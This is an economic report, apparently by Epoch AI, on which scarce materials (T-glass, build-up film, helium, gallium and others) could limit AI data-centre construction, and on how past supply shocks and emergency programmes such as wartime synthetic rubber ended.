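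Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, writes that the supply gap might close at the end of 2027 at the earliest. An analyst at the research firm Yole Group told Tom's Hardware that it could close in the second half of 2027. Both dates look optimistic if Hayashi is right about demand.

Nittobo could charge much more for its cloth. Tom's Hardware reports price rises of 20 to 30 percent, and in August the company said it had largely finished raising prices. TrendForce cites a report that Nittobo prefers stable prices while it expands, which would also protect its market position. Because Nittobo keeps prices below what buyers would pay, it allocates the cloth through negotiation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had reportedly booked most of its best cloth for 2026, and Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to ask for a share.

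The largest AI companies therefore suffer least. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says his company has secured all the components it needs. The supply of cloth probably limits how many advanced chips the whole industry can make, but there is little evidence that it was delaying the opening of frontier sites in December 2026.

### Substitutes for the cloth

A second supplier is the nearest alternative. In October a Taiwanese broker said that Taiwan Glass's T-glass had passed customers' tests and was already in tight supply, according to 三立新聞網's *T-glass擴產追不上需求！「這大廠」明年EPS拚4.4元 法人喊目標價81元* (2026). The broker was recommending the company's shares and did not show that Taiwan Glass can match Nittobo's quality in large volumes. Still, customer approval is often the slowest step for a new supplier.

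Substrates with a solid glass core would need no cloth. The Japanese company DNP is sending samples to substrate makers and will spend ¥43 billion on a production line, but it expects mass production only in fiscal 2030, according to IT之家's *DNP斥资430亿日元建设TGV玻璃芯基板量产线，目标2030财年量产* (2026). Nittobo will probably have multiplied its capacity by then.

Caution about demand is one reason for the slow response. Nittobo expanded some years ago to supply 5G networks, but the expected orders did not come, and AI demand only later filled the spare capacity (小島, 2026, *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり*). The company therefore has reason to fear that the AI boom will end after it builds more furnaces.

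### Build-up film

Build-up film covers both sides of the substrate's core. The manufacturer presses on a layer of film, drills tiny holes with a laser, plates copper wiring on top and repeats, often many times. The film must insulate, stick to copper and stay flat while carrying wires much finer than those of an ordinary circuit board. The usual product is Ajinomoto build-up film (ABF), named after the Japanese food company that makes it.

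Industry estimates commonly put Ajinomoto's share of the film market above 90 percent, but there is little evidence on how much film is in stock or how long it takes to expand production. Film resin slowly hardens even in cold storage, so substrate makers cannot keep many years' supply. The Yole analyst warns that any rise in demand for the film could cause a shortage, because the substrate industry has long worked on thin margins and keeps little spare capacity.

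*FOPLP leads production as CoPoS advances glass packaging* (Kuo, 2026) finds that film-based substrates face cost and warping problems as packages get bigger, which is pushing the industry toward glass. A glass core replaces the glass cloth, but most designs still put build-up film on top of it. Glass cores would therefore reduce dependence on Nittobo, which makes the cloth, much more than dependence on Ajinomoto, which makes the film.

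### Why by-products respond slowly to price

Nittobo can build furnaces if it expects to sell more T-glass. Producers of helium, gallium and germanium have less freedom, because they usually recover these materials while making something else:

by-product output = output of main product × by-product content × share recovered

Suppose the natural gas in a field contains 0.05 percent helium. Each cubic meter of helium comes with about 2,000 cubic meters of gas, which would sell for around $700 at 35 cents per cubic meter. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, gives a base price for helium of about $12 per cubic meter. If that price doubled, the field's revenue would rise by less than 2 percent, so no company would drill for more gas because of it.

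A higher gallium price can increase the share recovered, but producers need equipment to recover it. Atlantic Alumina plans to recover up to 50 tons of gallium a year at its Louisiana refinery, alongside more than a million tons of alumina, the raw material for aluminum. At the average 2025 import price of $580 per kilogram, the gallium would be worth $29 million. If alumina sold for $400 a ton, that would be about 7 percent of the alumina revenue, which is enough to justify a recovery unit but not a new refinery. USGS found no published timeline for the project.

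Production of the main product can also fall while the by-product is scarce. In late 2023, Nyrstar suspended its zinc mines in Tennessee because zinc prices were falling and costs rising, according to USGS's *Germanium*. A nearby smelter had been recovering germanium from their ore. China had restricted germanium exports months earlier, but zinc prices influenced the decision more than germanium prices did.

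### Helium and bromine

Etching a chip with plasma, an electrically charged gas, heats the wafer. Helium flows through the narrow gap behind the wafer and carries the heat to a cooled support. Helium conducts heat very well and reacts with almost nothing. Goodin says other gases can replace helium in some uses, such as welding, but nothing can replace it for cooling below −256 degrees Celsius.

The world produced about 190 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, including 81 million in the United States, 63 million in Qatar, 18 million in Russia and 11 million in Algeria. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index by country is about 3,200. Asian chipmakers are more exposed than this global figure suggests. The Asia Group's *AI & Data Centers* (2026) reports that South Korea bought 55 percent of its helium from the Gulf, and Taiwan 69 percent, before war interrupted shipments in 2026.

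Helium stocks are modest because liquid helium gradually boils off, even in insulated containers. The US government has no stockpile, although companies store helium in underground caverns in Texas. In spring 2026 South Korea reportedly had enough to last until June, according to Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*. Chipmakers are recycling more of their helium. New plants can take years, but six small US operations started in 2025. Some new fields hold helium without oil or natural gas to sell alongside it, so their output responds to helium prices.

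Chipmakers can also outbid other users. If they buy a quarter of the world's helium at $12 per cubic meter, it costs them about $570 million a year. Tripling the price would add $1.1 billion, which is small compared with the roughly $725 billion of AI spending that hyperscalers have announced for 2026. In the United States, balloons and airships use as much helium as the entire category that includes semiconductors, so lower-value users could give up a lot before chip factories ran short.

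Bromine reaches chip factories as hydrogen bromide, a gas that etches silicon much faster than the thin oxide layer beneath it. This lets the etching stop at the right depth. Chlorine-based gases can replace it for some uses, but a factory would have to adjust and retest each step.

Israel and Jordan extract bromine from the Dead Sea. Israel supplied 83 percent of US bromine imports from 2021 to 2024, and Jordan supplied 12 percent, according to USGS's *Bromine* (2026). Outside the United States, Israel produces the most bromine and Jordan is second with 26 percent of output, so together they make more than half. The United States also produces bromine. Most of the world's supply goes to uses other than chipmaking, such as flame retardants, drilling fluids and water treatment, and could be diverted in an emergency. Turning it into gas pure enough for chips would be harder. There is little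 evidence on who can do that or how much of the gas they store.

### Gallium and germanium

Gallium nitride transistors switch quickly and waste little energy, which helps power converters fit into crowded racks. Gallium arsenide is used in lasers for some optical links. Silicon or silicon carbide transistors can replace gallium nitride ones, but the converters usually waste more energy or take up more space. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some lasers.

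China produced 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, according to USGS's *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). US users held 3,400 kilograms at the end of the year, enough for about 65 days. Asian Metal's *Gallium Industry Annual Report 2025* puts Chinese producers' stocks at about 110 tons, nearly six years of US consumption.

But the United States uses only 19 tons of gallium a year, and Schnebele estimates that other countries have about 120 tons of annual capacity, most of it idle. The Louisiana refinery alone could supply more than twice US consumption. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* describes another plant planned at an Australian alumina refinery. China therefore dominates gallium production more because of low prices than because other countries lack ore.

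Germanium is harder to get. Cable makers add it to the core of optical fiber so that light bends back toward the center. Pure-silica cores with a modified outer layer also work, but generally cost more. US imports of germanium metal fell from 21 tons in 2024 to 7 tons in 2025, according to USGS's *Germanium* (2026), while gallium imports more than doubled. In *USA bolsters downstream germanium refining capabilities for military applications*, Project Blue puts the price outside China near $5,000 per kilogram and does not expect the Tennessee smelter to produce germanium before 2030. A planned South Korean unit would add only 10 tons a year. Recycling supplies some of the germanium for US fiber and satellite solar cells, but public data on stocks are poor.

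### High-purity quartz

Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles and slowly pull out a single crystal. The melt dissolves a little of the crucible's inner wall, so even traces of metal in the quartz can spoil the wafers. Most of the purest natural quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, run by two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp. Estimates of their share commonly range from 70 to 90 percent, partly because definitions of "high purity" differ.

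Synthetic quartz can be even purer, but it costs more, and crucible makers would need time to switch. Solar panel makers also use many crucibles and could give up some supply to chipmakers. Outsiders know little about stocks of quartz and crucibles. Quartz did not appear scarce in 2025, when its production value had one of the largest falls among US industrial minerals (USGS 2026).

### Ranking the materials

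The table ranks the materials by how concentrated their supply is and how hard it would be for the AI industry to do without them over the next few years. The concentration column includes both companies and countries, which pose different risks. A fire at one Nittobo plant could cut the supply of T-glass, but China has many gallium producers, and only a government decision could stop them all.

| Material | Main source | Concentration (1 = highest) | Doing without (1 = hardest) | Evidence |
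|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-glass | Nittobo, about 90% | 3 | 1 | Good |
| Build-up film | Ajinomoto, probably over 90% | 2 | 2 | Thin |
| High-purity quartz | Spruce Pine, probably over 70% | 4 | 3 | Thin |
| Helium | United States 43%, Qatar 33% | 7 | 4 | Good |
| Bromine | Israel and Jordan | 6 | 5 | Thin for chip-grade gas |
| Germanium | China, probably over half | 5 | 6 | Fair |
| Gallium | China, 99% | 1 | 7 | Good |

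T-glass ranks first for difficulty because the world's richest buyers have spent almost three years looking for more of it. Build-up film could belong there instead, since glass cores would not replace it, but the industry has not yet had to cope with a comparable shortage of it. Helium ranks above bromine because chip factories use it in more steps, though a shortage of purified hydrogen bromide might be harder to relieve. The lowest rankings are more certain because a converter maker can redesign its product around silicon transistors, while a chip packager has no equally good substitute for T-glass.

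## How past supply crises ended

Buyers have lost part of their supply of several of these inputs before, and many coped sooner than forecasters expected. Recovery time is the time from the start of a shortage until buyers can again get the input as fast as they need it, or can do without it. Buyers can recover before the lost supply returns if they find another source or a way to use less. Recovery time also differs between buyers, since a company with money and stockpiles may hardly notice a shortage that shuts down a laboratory.

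### Why a year differs from a month

In the first month of a shortage, a buyer can do little except use its stocks and outbid other buyers. Chip factories need helium so pure that changing suppliers takes months of tests, according to Scientific American. Over a year, a factory can approve another supplier or install recycling equipment, and producers can restart idle plants.

Economists measure these responses with elasticities, the percentage by which buyers cut their use, or producers raise their output, when the price rises by 1 percent. For small losses,

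price rise ≈ share of supply lost ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

If 10 percent of supply disappears and the elasticities of supply and demand add up to 0.1 in the first month, the price has to roughly double. If they add up to 0.5 a year later, the price only has to be 20 percent above its original level. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) makes this point about fuel and electricity, whose prices jump because demand hardly responds at first.

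Stocks give buyers time to make the slower changes:

months until stocks run out = months of normal use in stock ÷ (share lost − share saved − share replaced)

A buyer with three months of stock that loses 30 percent of its deliveries can keep operating for ten months. If it also cuts its use by 10 percent and replaces a third of the lost deliveries, it can keep operating for 30 months. The shortage ends for that buyer once savings and replacements equal the loss, even if the original supplier hasn't recovered.

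### Olson's argument and the Japanese earthquake

The economist Mancur Olson argued that attacks on an enemy's supplies in the two world wars often disappointed the attackers because the enemy found substitutes for what it lost, according to a commentary on VoxEU. Between August and October 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings, yet German arms production hardly changed. Many machines had used ball bearings where plain bearings would do, and Germany quickly moved workers and equipment to rebuild the capacity elsewhere.

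Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories before the Second World War. By 1942 its food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first months, but the calories each person ate stayed about the same. Olson concluded that no good is essential in itself, and that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury." He criticized planners' models that assumed fixed proportions between inputs.

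He also cautioned that substitution works best in a rich economy, where every good has many unimportant uses, and when the enemy interrupts only part of the supply. In 1944 Germany lost access to Romania's oilfields, and repeated bombing of German synthetic oil plants permanently pushed supply below consumption. By December, German plans for the Ardennes offensive relied on capturing Allied fuel.

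The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011 gave economists evidence that factories need their inputs in fixed proportions. Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar studied Japanese-owned plants in the United States that relied on parts from Japan. The plants' output fell almost one for one with their imports in the following months. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between Japanese parts and other parts, and only 0.03 between all parts and the plants' own labor and equipment. The damage to Japan's economy as a whole was proportionally smaller. Vasco Carvalho and three colleagues estimated that the disaster, including its spread through supply chains, reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points over the next year.

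The results differed depending on whether carmakers could do without the missing product. A Merck factory near Fukushima that shut down was the world's only source of Xirallic, a pigment that makes car paint sparkle. Ford told dealers to stop ordering certain blacks and reds and kept building cars in other colors. The chipmaker Renesas's Naka factory, which made controllers that cars cannot run without, also shut down. Carmakers and other companies sent up to 2,500 people a day to help repair it, and it restarted in less than three months.

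Fixed proportions therefore describe one factory well over a few weeks, but Olson's argument better describes an economy over a year. A builder waiting for a single circuit breaker is in the same position as the American car plants.

### Rare earths, 2010

In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near disputed islands, and traders soon reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. China mined more than 90 percent of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in magnets, catalysts and glass polish. Beijing denied ordering an embargo, and Japanese port data leave some doubt about how complete it was. Some Japanese firms had several months of stock, and shipments resumed after about two months.

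China's 2010 rare earth embargo ended for political reasons, but prices took longer to come back down because China had also cut its export quota for the whole world by 40 percent that year. Several rare earths rose tenfold or more by mid-2011, then lost most of the gain by the end of 2012. Eugene Gholz, a political scientist who reviewed the episode in 2014, found that exporters had evaded the quotas and that many users turned out to need less rare earth material. New supply contributed little in the first two years, since the Australian company Lynas opened its Malaysian refinery only in late 2012. Molycorp, which had revived the main US mine, went bankrupt in 2015.

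### Chips, 2020 to 2023

The chip shortage began with a rise in demand. Carmakers canceled orders in the spring of 2020, and foundries gave the freed capacity to makers of computers and phones. When car sales recovered, that capacity was no longer available. A US Commerce Department survey found that demand for the scarcest chips was up to 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019, while the typical buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days to less than five. A freeze in Texas and a fire at Renesas's Naka factory worsened the shortage. Carmakers built roughly 8 to 10 million fewer cars in 2021 than they had planned.

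Some companies redesigned their products during the chip shortage. Tesla rewrote its software to run on chips from new suppliers, and General Motors sold some cars without heated seats. The first broad relief came in mid-2022, about a year and a half after the shortage became serious, when people bought fewer computers and phones. Most carmakers had to wait until 2023. New capacity helped, but weaker demand from other industries was at least as important.

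### Neon and German gas, 2022

Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, made about half of the neon pure enough for the lasers that print patterns on chips. Both stopped work when Russia invaded in 2022. Chipmakers had enough neon in stock to last weeks or months, partly because they had begun keeping more and finding other sources after the 2014 conflict in Crimea. Spot prices rose steeply, but no major chipmaker had to stop. Stocks covered the first months, and then chipmakers turned to new suppliers and used less neon. South Korea's SK Hynix was buying 40 percent of its neon at home by October, and prices had fallen a long way by 2023. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The AI economy runs on helium* that the shock also led factories to invest in recycling.

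Russia supplied 55 percent of Germany's gas in 2021. It cut deliveries through the main pipeline in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Germany's storage, when full, holds about a quarter of the gas the country uses in a year. Industry leaders predicted collapse, but economists including Rüdiger Bachmann and Benjamin Moll had estimated in March 2022 that losing Russian energy would reduce GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent.

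Within weeks, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium were sending more gas. *The Power of Substitution*, a later review by Moll and two colleagues, found that Germany had cut its consumption by about 20 percent, with industry saving 26 percent and households 17. Storage was full by mid-November. The wholesale price passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August, but by January it was below its level just before the invasion. Germany had only a mild recession that winter. Chemical plants and other heavy users of gas cut their output sharply, but as far as Epoch AI knows, Europe's most profitable factories mostly kept running.

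### Quartz in 2024 and Nexperia in 2025

Hurricane Helene stopped production at both quartz companies in Spruce Pine in September 2024, briefly cutting off most of the world's supply of the purest natural quartz. But the mines suffered little damage, and the companies and their customers had stocks elsewhere. Sibelco restarted production about two weeks after the storm. There were no reports of chip factories stopping for lack of quartz crucibles, and repairs and stocks ended the shortage before anyone needed to redesign anything.

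Nexperia makes simple transistors and diodes that cost a few cents each. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at the Chinese-owned company. China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips. Carmakers had only weeks of stock. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut it elsewhere, and German suppliers reduced working hours.

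Exports resumed under exemptions about five weeks after the ban, following a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The relief came almost entirely from politics, since carmakers could not test and approve similar parts from other manufacturers that quickly. The settlement was incomplete, because Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and that dispute continued into 2026.

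### Helium, 2026

The war with Iran began at the end of February 2026. Qatar's Ras Laffan complex stopped work on March 2 after Iranian attacks, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked exports. TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain* (2026) estimates that the world lost 27 to 30 percent of its helium supply and that spot prices rose 40 to 100 percent within weeks.

The market had been in surplus. Lichtenberg puts 2025 supply at about 184 million cubic meters and demand at 170 million. Removing 30 percent of that supply leaves about 129 million, which is 41 million, or 24 percent, below demand.

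Stored helium could cover much of this gap. Chip companies use about a quarter of the world's helium, and existing caverns hold more than a year's supply for them, according to a Moody's analyst quoted in Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. A quarter of the world's 170 million cubic meters a year is about 42 million, so the caverns held enough to fill the whole gap for at least a year if their owners released it. Long-term storage depends on caverns because liquid helium lasts only about 45 days in a container. Only three large salt caverns store helium, and one is in Russia.

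Suppliers rationed the remaining helium. Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026) reported in April that some customers would get only half their normal amount. Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026) reported that chipmakers and hospitals got priority, while researchers ranked with sellers of party balloons. One imaging center at Massachusetts General Hospital could get no liquid helium from its supplier, and Japanese laboratories without recycling equipment increasingly had to shut down instruments. This was Olson's substitution, except that price and contracts decided which uses counted as essential.

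Recycling also protected some chipmakers. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) reports that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. At that rate, a given stock lasts five to ten times as long as it would without recycling. Scientific American reports that most other factories never installed the pipes to recycle helium because it was cheap enough to release into the air.

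In the 2026 helium shortage, new supply came mainly from the United States. Taiwan had bought nearly 88 percent of its rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July, the United States was the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Export restrictions made the shortage worse. China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10 (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*), and Russia also restricted its exports (Euronews, 2026, *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze*).

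The US chip industry's association warned in 2023 that a helium disruption would probably cause shocks to chipmaking worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*. Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson could not measure any effect on chip production or sales. The foundry GlobalFoundries expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin each quarter. In November a chemistry professor told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had heard of no plant closures, although one of Minnesota chipmaker Polar Semiconductor's three suppliers was restricting deliveries. Epoch AI predicted in April that AI chips would not be the ones to run short, and that has been right so far.

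The largest chipmakers recovered almost immediately, but the shortage continues for everyone else. By October, spot prices for helium had tripled to between $600 and $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, according to 财联社, a Chinese news agency. Buyers with regular suppliers have paid less. Japan's largest industrial gas company raised its helium prices by an average of just over 30 percent in July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

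Forecasts of when supply would fully recover have been poor. In June, Qatar's prime minister expected normal gas production within a few weeks (Egypt Independent, 2026, *Qatar to resume normal LNG production "within a few weeks"*). At least 20 shipments of liquefied natural gas (LNG) passed through the strait between early September and late October (Sergie, 2026, *Qatar is ramping up liquefied natural gas exports as prices surge*). Helium production has also partly restarted, but traffic is still far below its prewar level. In December, Qatar's energy minister said that two damaged LNG production lines, which account for 17 percent of the country's output, would not return until mid- to late 2029 (Varghese, 2026, *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*).

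The helium shortage may end before those repairs are finished. If Qatar's helium output falls in proportion to its LNG output, the two lines account for about 5 percent of world supply, or 9 million cubic meters a year, which is less than the 2025 surplus of 14 million. In Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026), the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth likewise said that the shortage would probably end at once if the strait opened.

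If it stays mostly closed, stocks become a worry. Covering the full gap of 41 million cubic meters a year from the caverns would have taken about 31 million cubic meters over nine months. Rationing, American exports and the partial restart have kept the actual withdrawal smaller, but chipmakers were comfortable in 2026 partly because suppliers drew on stored gas, which they can use only once.

### The seven shocks compared

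Times run from the start of each shortage.

| Shock | Supply lost | Stocks | First relief | Full relief | What did most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths, 2010 | Most of Japan's imports, by traders' accounts | Several months at some firms | 2 months | About 2 years for prices | Politics, then thrift |
| Chips, 2020 to 2023 | Little, but demand outgrew supply | Under 5 days by 2021 | About 18 months | 2.5 to 3 years | Weaker demand, new supply, some redesign |
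| Neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade neon | Weeks to months | Weeks | About a year | Stocks, new supply, thrift |
| German gas, 2022 | 55% of supply | A quarter of a year's use when full | Weeks | 7 or 8 months | New supply, thrift |
| Quartz, 2024 | Most of the purest natural quartz | Probably months | 2 weeks | A few months at most | Repairs, stocks |
| Nexperia, 2025 | About 70% of the company's chips | Weeks | 5 weeks | Incomplete in early 2026 | Politics |
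| Helium, 2026 | 27% to 30% of world supply | At least 3 months of world use | Weeks for chipmakers | None after 9 months | Stocks, rationing, US supply |

The crises that ended quickly began with a sudden loss of supply while demand stayed roughly the same. Either someone could reverse the loss by repairing a plant or making a deal, or other producers already had supplies to sell. New mines and factories hardly helped in the first year. Germany's first LNG terminal opened in December 2022, months after gas prices had peaked.

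In most of these cases, buyers got through by using stocks and cutting their least valuable uses. Redesign helped some carmakers in 2021, but overall it helped less than Olson's argument might suggest. Stocks were also the clearest difference between the neon and Nexperia shocks. Both removed a large share of the supply of a cheap input that takes months to replace, but the only buyers that had to stop production were those with just weeks of stock.

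### Whether transformers are the exception

Power transformers have been hard to get in the United States since about 2021, so this shortage has already lasted longer than any in the table. Unlike the shortages that ended quickly, it can't be resolved by repairing a plant or lifting a ban. Utilities keep some spares, but they use so many types of transformer that a spare often fits only a few sites. They can postpone replacing old units, but there is no large group of buyers with nonessential uses who could give up their share.

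The chip shortage is a closer comparison because it came from demand, as do the current shortages of gas turbines and T-glass, the cloth in chip packages. In Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*, two BlackRock fund managers make the same distinction for microchips, blaming supply disruptions for the price rises of 2020 and booming demand for those of 2026.

Shortages of this kind last as long as demand keeps growing nearly as fast as production. Suppose buyers want 20 percent more than factories make, and output grows 10 percent a year. If demand stops growing, the gap closes in

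ln(1.2) ÷ ln(1.1) ≈ 1.9 years

If demand grows 5 percent a year, the gap closes in 3.9 years, but at 10 percent it never closes. Even after the gap closes, factories still have to work through the backlog. A modest change in AI spending could therefore hasten or delay relief by years.

The transformer shortage is thus an ordinary demand-driven one, made worse by utilities' reliance on a few trusted manufacturers. As with helium, how long it lasts depends on the buyer, and it will probably end sooner for a developer willing to buy from less familiar factories.

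### Cases that ended badly

Alarming forecasts make people remember the crises that fizzled out, which may make recovery look easier than it is. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect*, argues that chip supply managers have always solved such problems quickly, with little effect on sales. But sales figures can miss the harm to companies that buy chips. During the shortage of 2020 to 2023, chip sales rose by about a quarter in 2021 to a record, while carmakers lost production of millions of cars that year because they lacked chips.

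One way to test the objection is to add transformers, gas turbines and T-glass, which were slow cases. That makes ten shortages, and in five of them most buyers could get what they needed within a year. All five began with a loss of supply, while four of the five slow ones, all except helium, came from growing demand. Ten cases that were not chosen at random cannot give a reliable success rate. But even with the slow cases included, shortages caused by lost supply tended to end sooner than those caused by growing demand, which gives little reason to expect transformers to recover as quickly as neon did.

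Another test is to follow one material through all its shortages, including those that few people remember. Helium is in its fifth shortage since 2006, and the trade publication gasworld wrote that it had rarely been in surplus for almost 20 years. The first four shortages each lasted roughly one to two and a half years, much longer than the quartz and neon cases would suggest. All four ended, the third partly because the pandemic reduced demand. The fourth gave way to a glut that left some gas companies with expensive long-term contracts, as Burgess describes in *Plentiful helium supply has changed market*.

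Past crises provide the least evidence about supply losses that someone deliberately tries to prolong. China resumed shipments in 2010 and 2025 after a few weeks, so neither case shows how buyers would have managed for a year. Germany's loss of gas and the loss of neon supplies are more informative because much of the supply never returned, but in both cases other countries could sell more. In 1944, Germany had no other country to buy oil from, and bombers returned whenever it repaired its plants.

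## What an emergency program could speed up

Most past shortages ended through repairs, new suppliers, weaker demand or diplomacy. A government that needed to move faster could also use its own powers. Suppose the US government decides in December 2026 that, whatever the cost, 20 GW of AI data centers must be running within 18 months, by June 2028, in addition to what companies would have built anyway. That is about the combined facility power of all 99 sites on Epoch AI's November list.

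### Synthetic rubber in the Second World War

In early 1942, Japan's conquests cut off 97 percent of the US supply of natural rubber, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). The government had agreed in May 1941 to build plants for 40,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year, and after Pearl Harbor it raised the target in steps to 800,000. American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program* describes how the government financed nearly all of the 51 plants, leased them to companies for a dollar a year, and had rival companies standardize their factory plans while allowing them to pool their patents.

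The output figures come from *War Production in 1944* (Krug, 1945), and the monthly averages are calculated from them. A long ton is 1,016 kilograms.

| Period | Output in long tons | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,383 | 700 |
| 1942 | 22,434 | 1,900 |
| 1943 | 231,722 | 19,300 |
| 1944, first quarter | 159,603 | 53,200 |
| 1944, second quarter | 198,905 | 66,300 |
| 1944, third quarter | 193,603 | 64,500 |
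| 1944, fourth quarter | 201,000 | 67,000 |

The plants roughly reached the target rate of 800,000 tons a year (66,700 a month) in the second quarter of 1944, 28 to 30 months after Pearl Harbor. In the spring of 1941, Frank Howard of Standard Oil had told officials that the job would take 24 to 30 months, but the officials expected it to take 18. Eighteen months after Pearl Harbor was mid-1943, and output that year averaged 29 percent of the target rate.

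Official forecasts were too high even late in the program. In their September 1942 *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, Conant, Compton and Baruch hoped for 425,000 tons of the two main types of synthetic rubber by the end of 1943, but warned that delays of 120 days could cut that by more than half. The country made 254,000 tons of all types in 1942 and 1943 together. In August 1943 the rubber director, William Jeffers, predicted at least 250,000 tons for that year, according to the newspaper article *Rubber Enough*, which was still about 8 percent too high.

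The bottleneck was butadiene, a gas that companies could make from petroleum or alcohol. Planners favored petroleum because it was cheaper, but the process was new. The three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944 and then ran below their rated capacity. Alcohol plants made about three-quarters of all butadiene up to June 1944. Their product was more expensive, however, and in 1945 it cost 41 cents a pound, compared with 10.5 cents for butadiene from petroleum. A data center program would face a similar choice between small gas turbines, which burn more fuel but already work, and direct-current solar plants, whose suppliers have yet to scale up.

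The country relied on stocks of natural rubber while it built a synthetic rubber industry. Wilson (1945), in *Report of the Director of Rubber Programs*, says about 650,000 tons gave it two years to do so. Conant and his colleagues recommended rationing gasoline nationwide, purely to save tires. Wilson says no military operation was delayed by a lack of rubber, but Field calculates that an invasion of France in 1943 would have needed about 83,000 tons more than anyone could have found. Field also estimates that buying and storing enough natural rubber before the war would have cost $780 million, compared with $2.16 billion to build and run the synthetic plants.

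### Ventilators in 2020

The ventilator drive went much faster, because established companies already made the product. When covid arrived, the national stockpile had about 16,660 ventilators ready, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full* (2020). On March 27, President Trump said he would invoke the 1950 Defense Production Act and promised more than 100,000 additional ventilators within 100 days. Manufacturers then had to fill federal orders before other orders, as Sentinel Colorado's *Becoming king of ventilators may result in unexpected glut* explains.

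General Motors (GM) agreed to build 30,000 ventilators by August for nearly $500 million, in the first ventilator order under the Act (NPR's *GM will build 30,000 ventilators for U.S. government* (2020)). GM and Ford began deliveries by early May, about six weeks after the announcement. According to officials cited by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators on priority contracts had arrived by September, or about 30,000 a month from April. The Sun Journal had counted just over 94,000 when it reported that the stockpile faced a glut.

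By early summer most doctors were using ventilators only for the sickest patients, and the government canceled some of its orders. It also spent $200 million sending 8,722 ventilators abroad, some to countries with few cases, according to *US spent $200M to send thousands of ventilators to other countries* (Becker's Hospital Review). The health department's inspector general later audited ten contracts worth nearly $2.9 billion and found that the department had broken some of its own contracting rules (*HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements and HHS Policies*, HHS OIG).

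### xAI's 122 days in Memphis

The best-known private case is xAI's first Memphis cluster. xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that others told it to expect the build to take 24 months, but that it finished in 122 days and doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days.

xAI moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory in an industrial park that already had much of what the project needed. The site had a 20-inch water main, a 16-inch gas main and 8 MW of power from a neighboring substation, according to the *2025 xAI Update* (2025) from MLGW, the local utility. The gas main was especially useful because temporary gas turbines powered the first phase. A new substation did not bring the grid supply up to 150 MW until May 1, 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). That was less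 than a year after the project was announced, which is still very quick for a grid connection.

MLGW says xAI paid for the substation. Data Center Dynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee* adds that the utility would repay the $24 million through monthly rebates and then own the substation.

xAI moved quickly again at Colossus 2. Within six months of buying the warehouse, it had 119 chillers on site, enough to remove about 200 MW of heat. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* estimates that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to get as far.

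Reaching 20 GW would take 133 simultaneous projects the size of xAI's first 150 MW connection. The first builders can choose among several empty factories beside a gas main and a transmission line, but these sites may run out by the hundredth project.

### What the government can order

The Defense Production Act gives the government two main powers. It can put some orders ahead of others, which redirects equipment from other users within months but doesn't increase total supply. It can also fund new production through grants, loans and purchase commitments, which increases supply but usually takes years.

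On April 20, 2026, President Trump used the second power for the grid. He found that US industry could not supply enough transformers, high-voltage breakers, protective relays or core steel in time, and he waived some of the law's usual requirements (White House, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, 2026). This was one of five energy determinations that day, according to Pillsbury's *President Trump Defense Production Act Determinations United States Energy Sector*. The determinations do not require companies to do anything, according to Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*, and the one for the grid does not specify an amount of money. President Biden issued a similar determination for transformers in June 2022 (White House, *Memorandum on Presidential Determination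 Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, 2022), and buyers were still waiting more than two years for large units in 2026.

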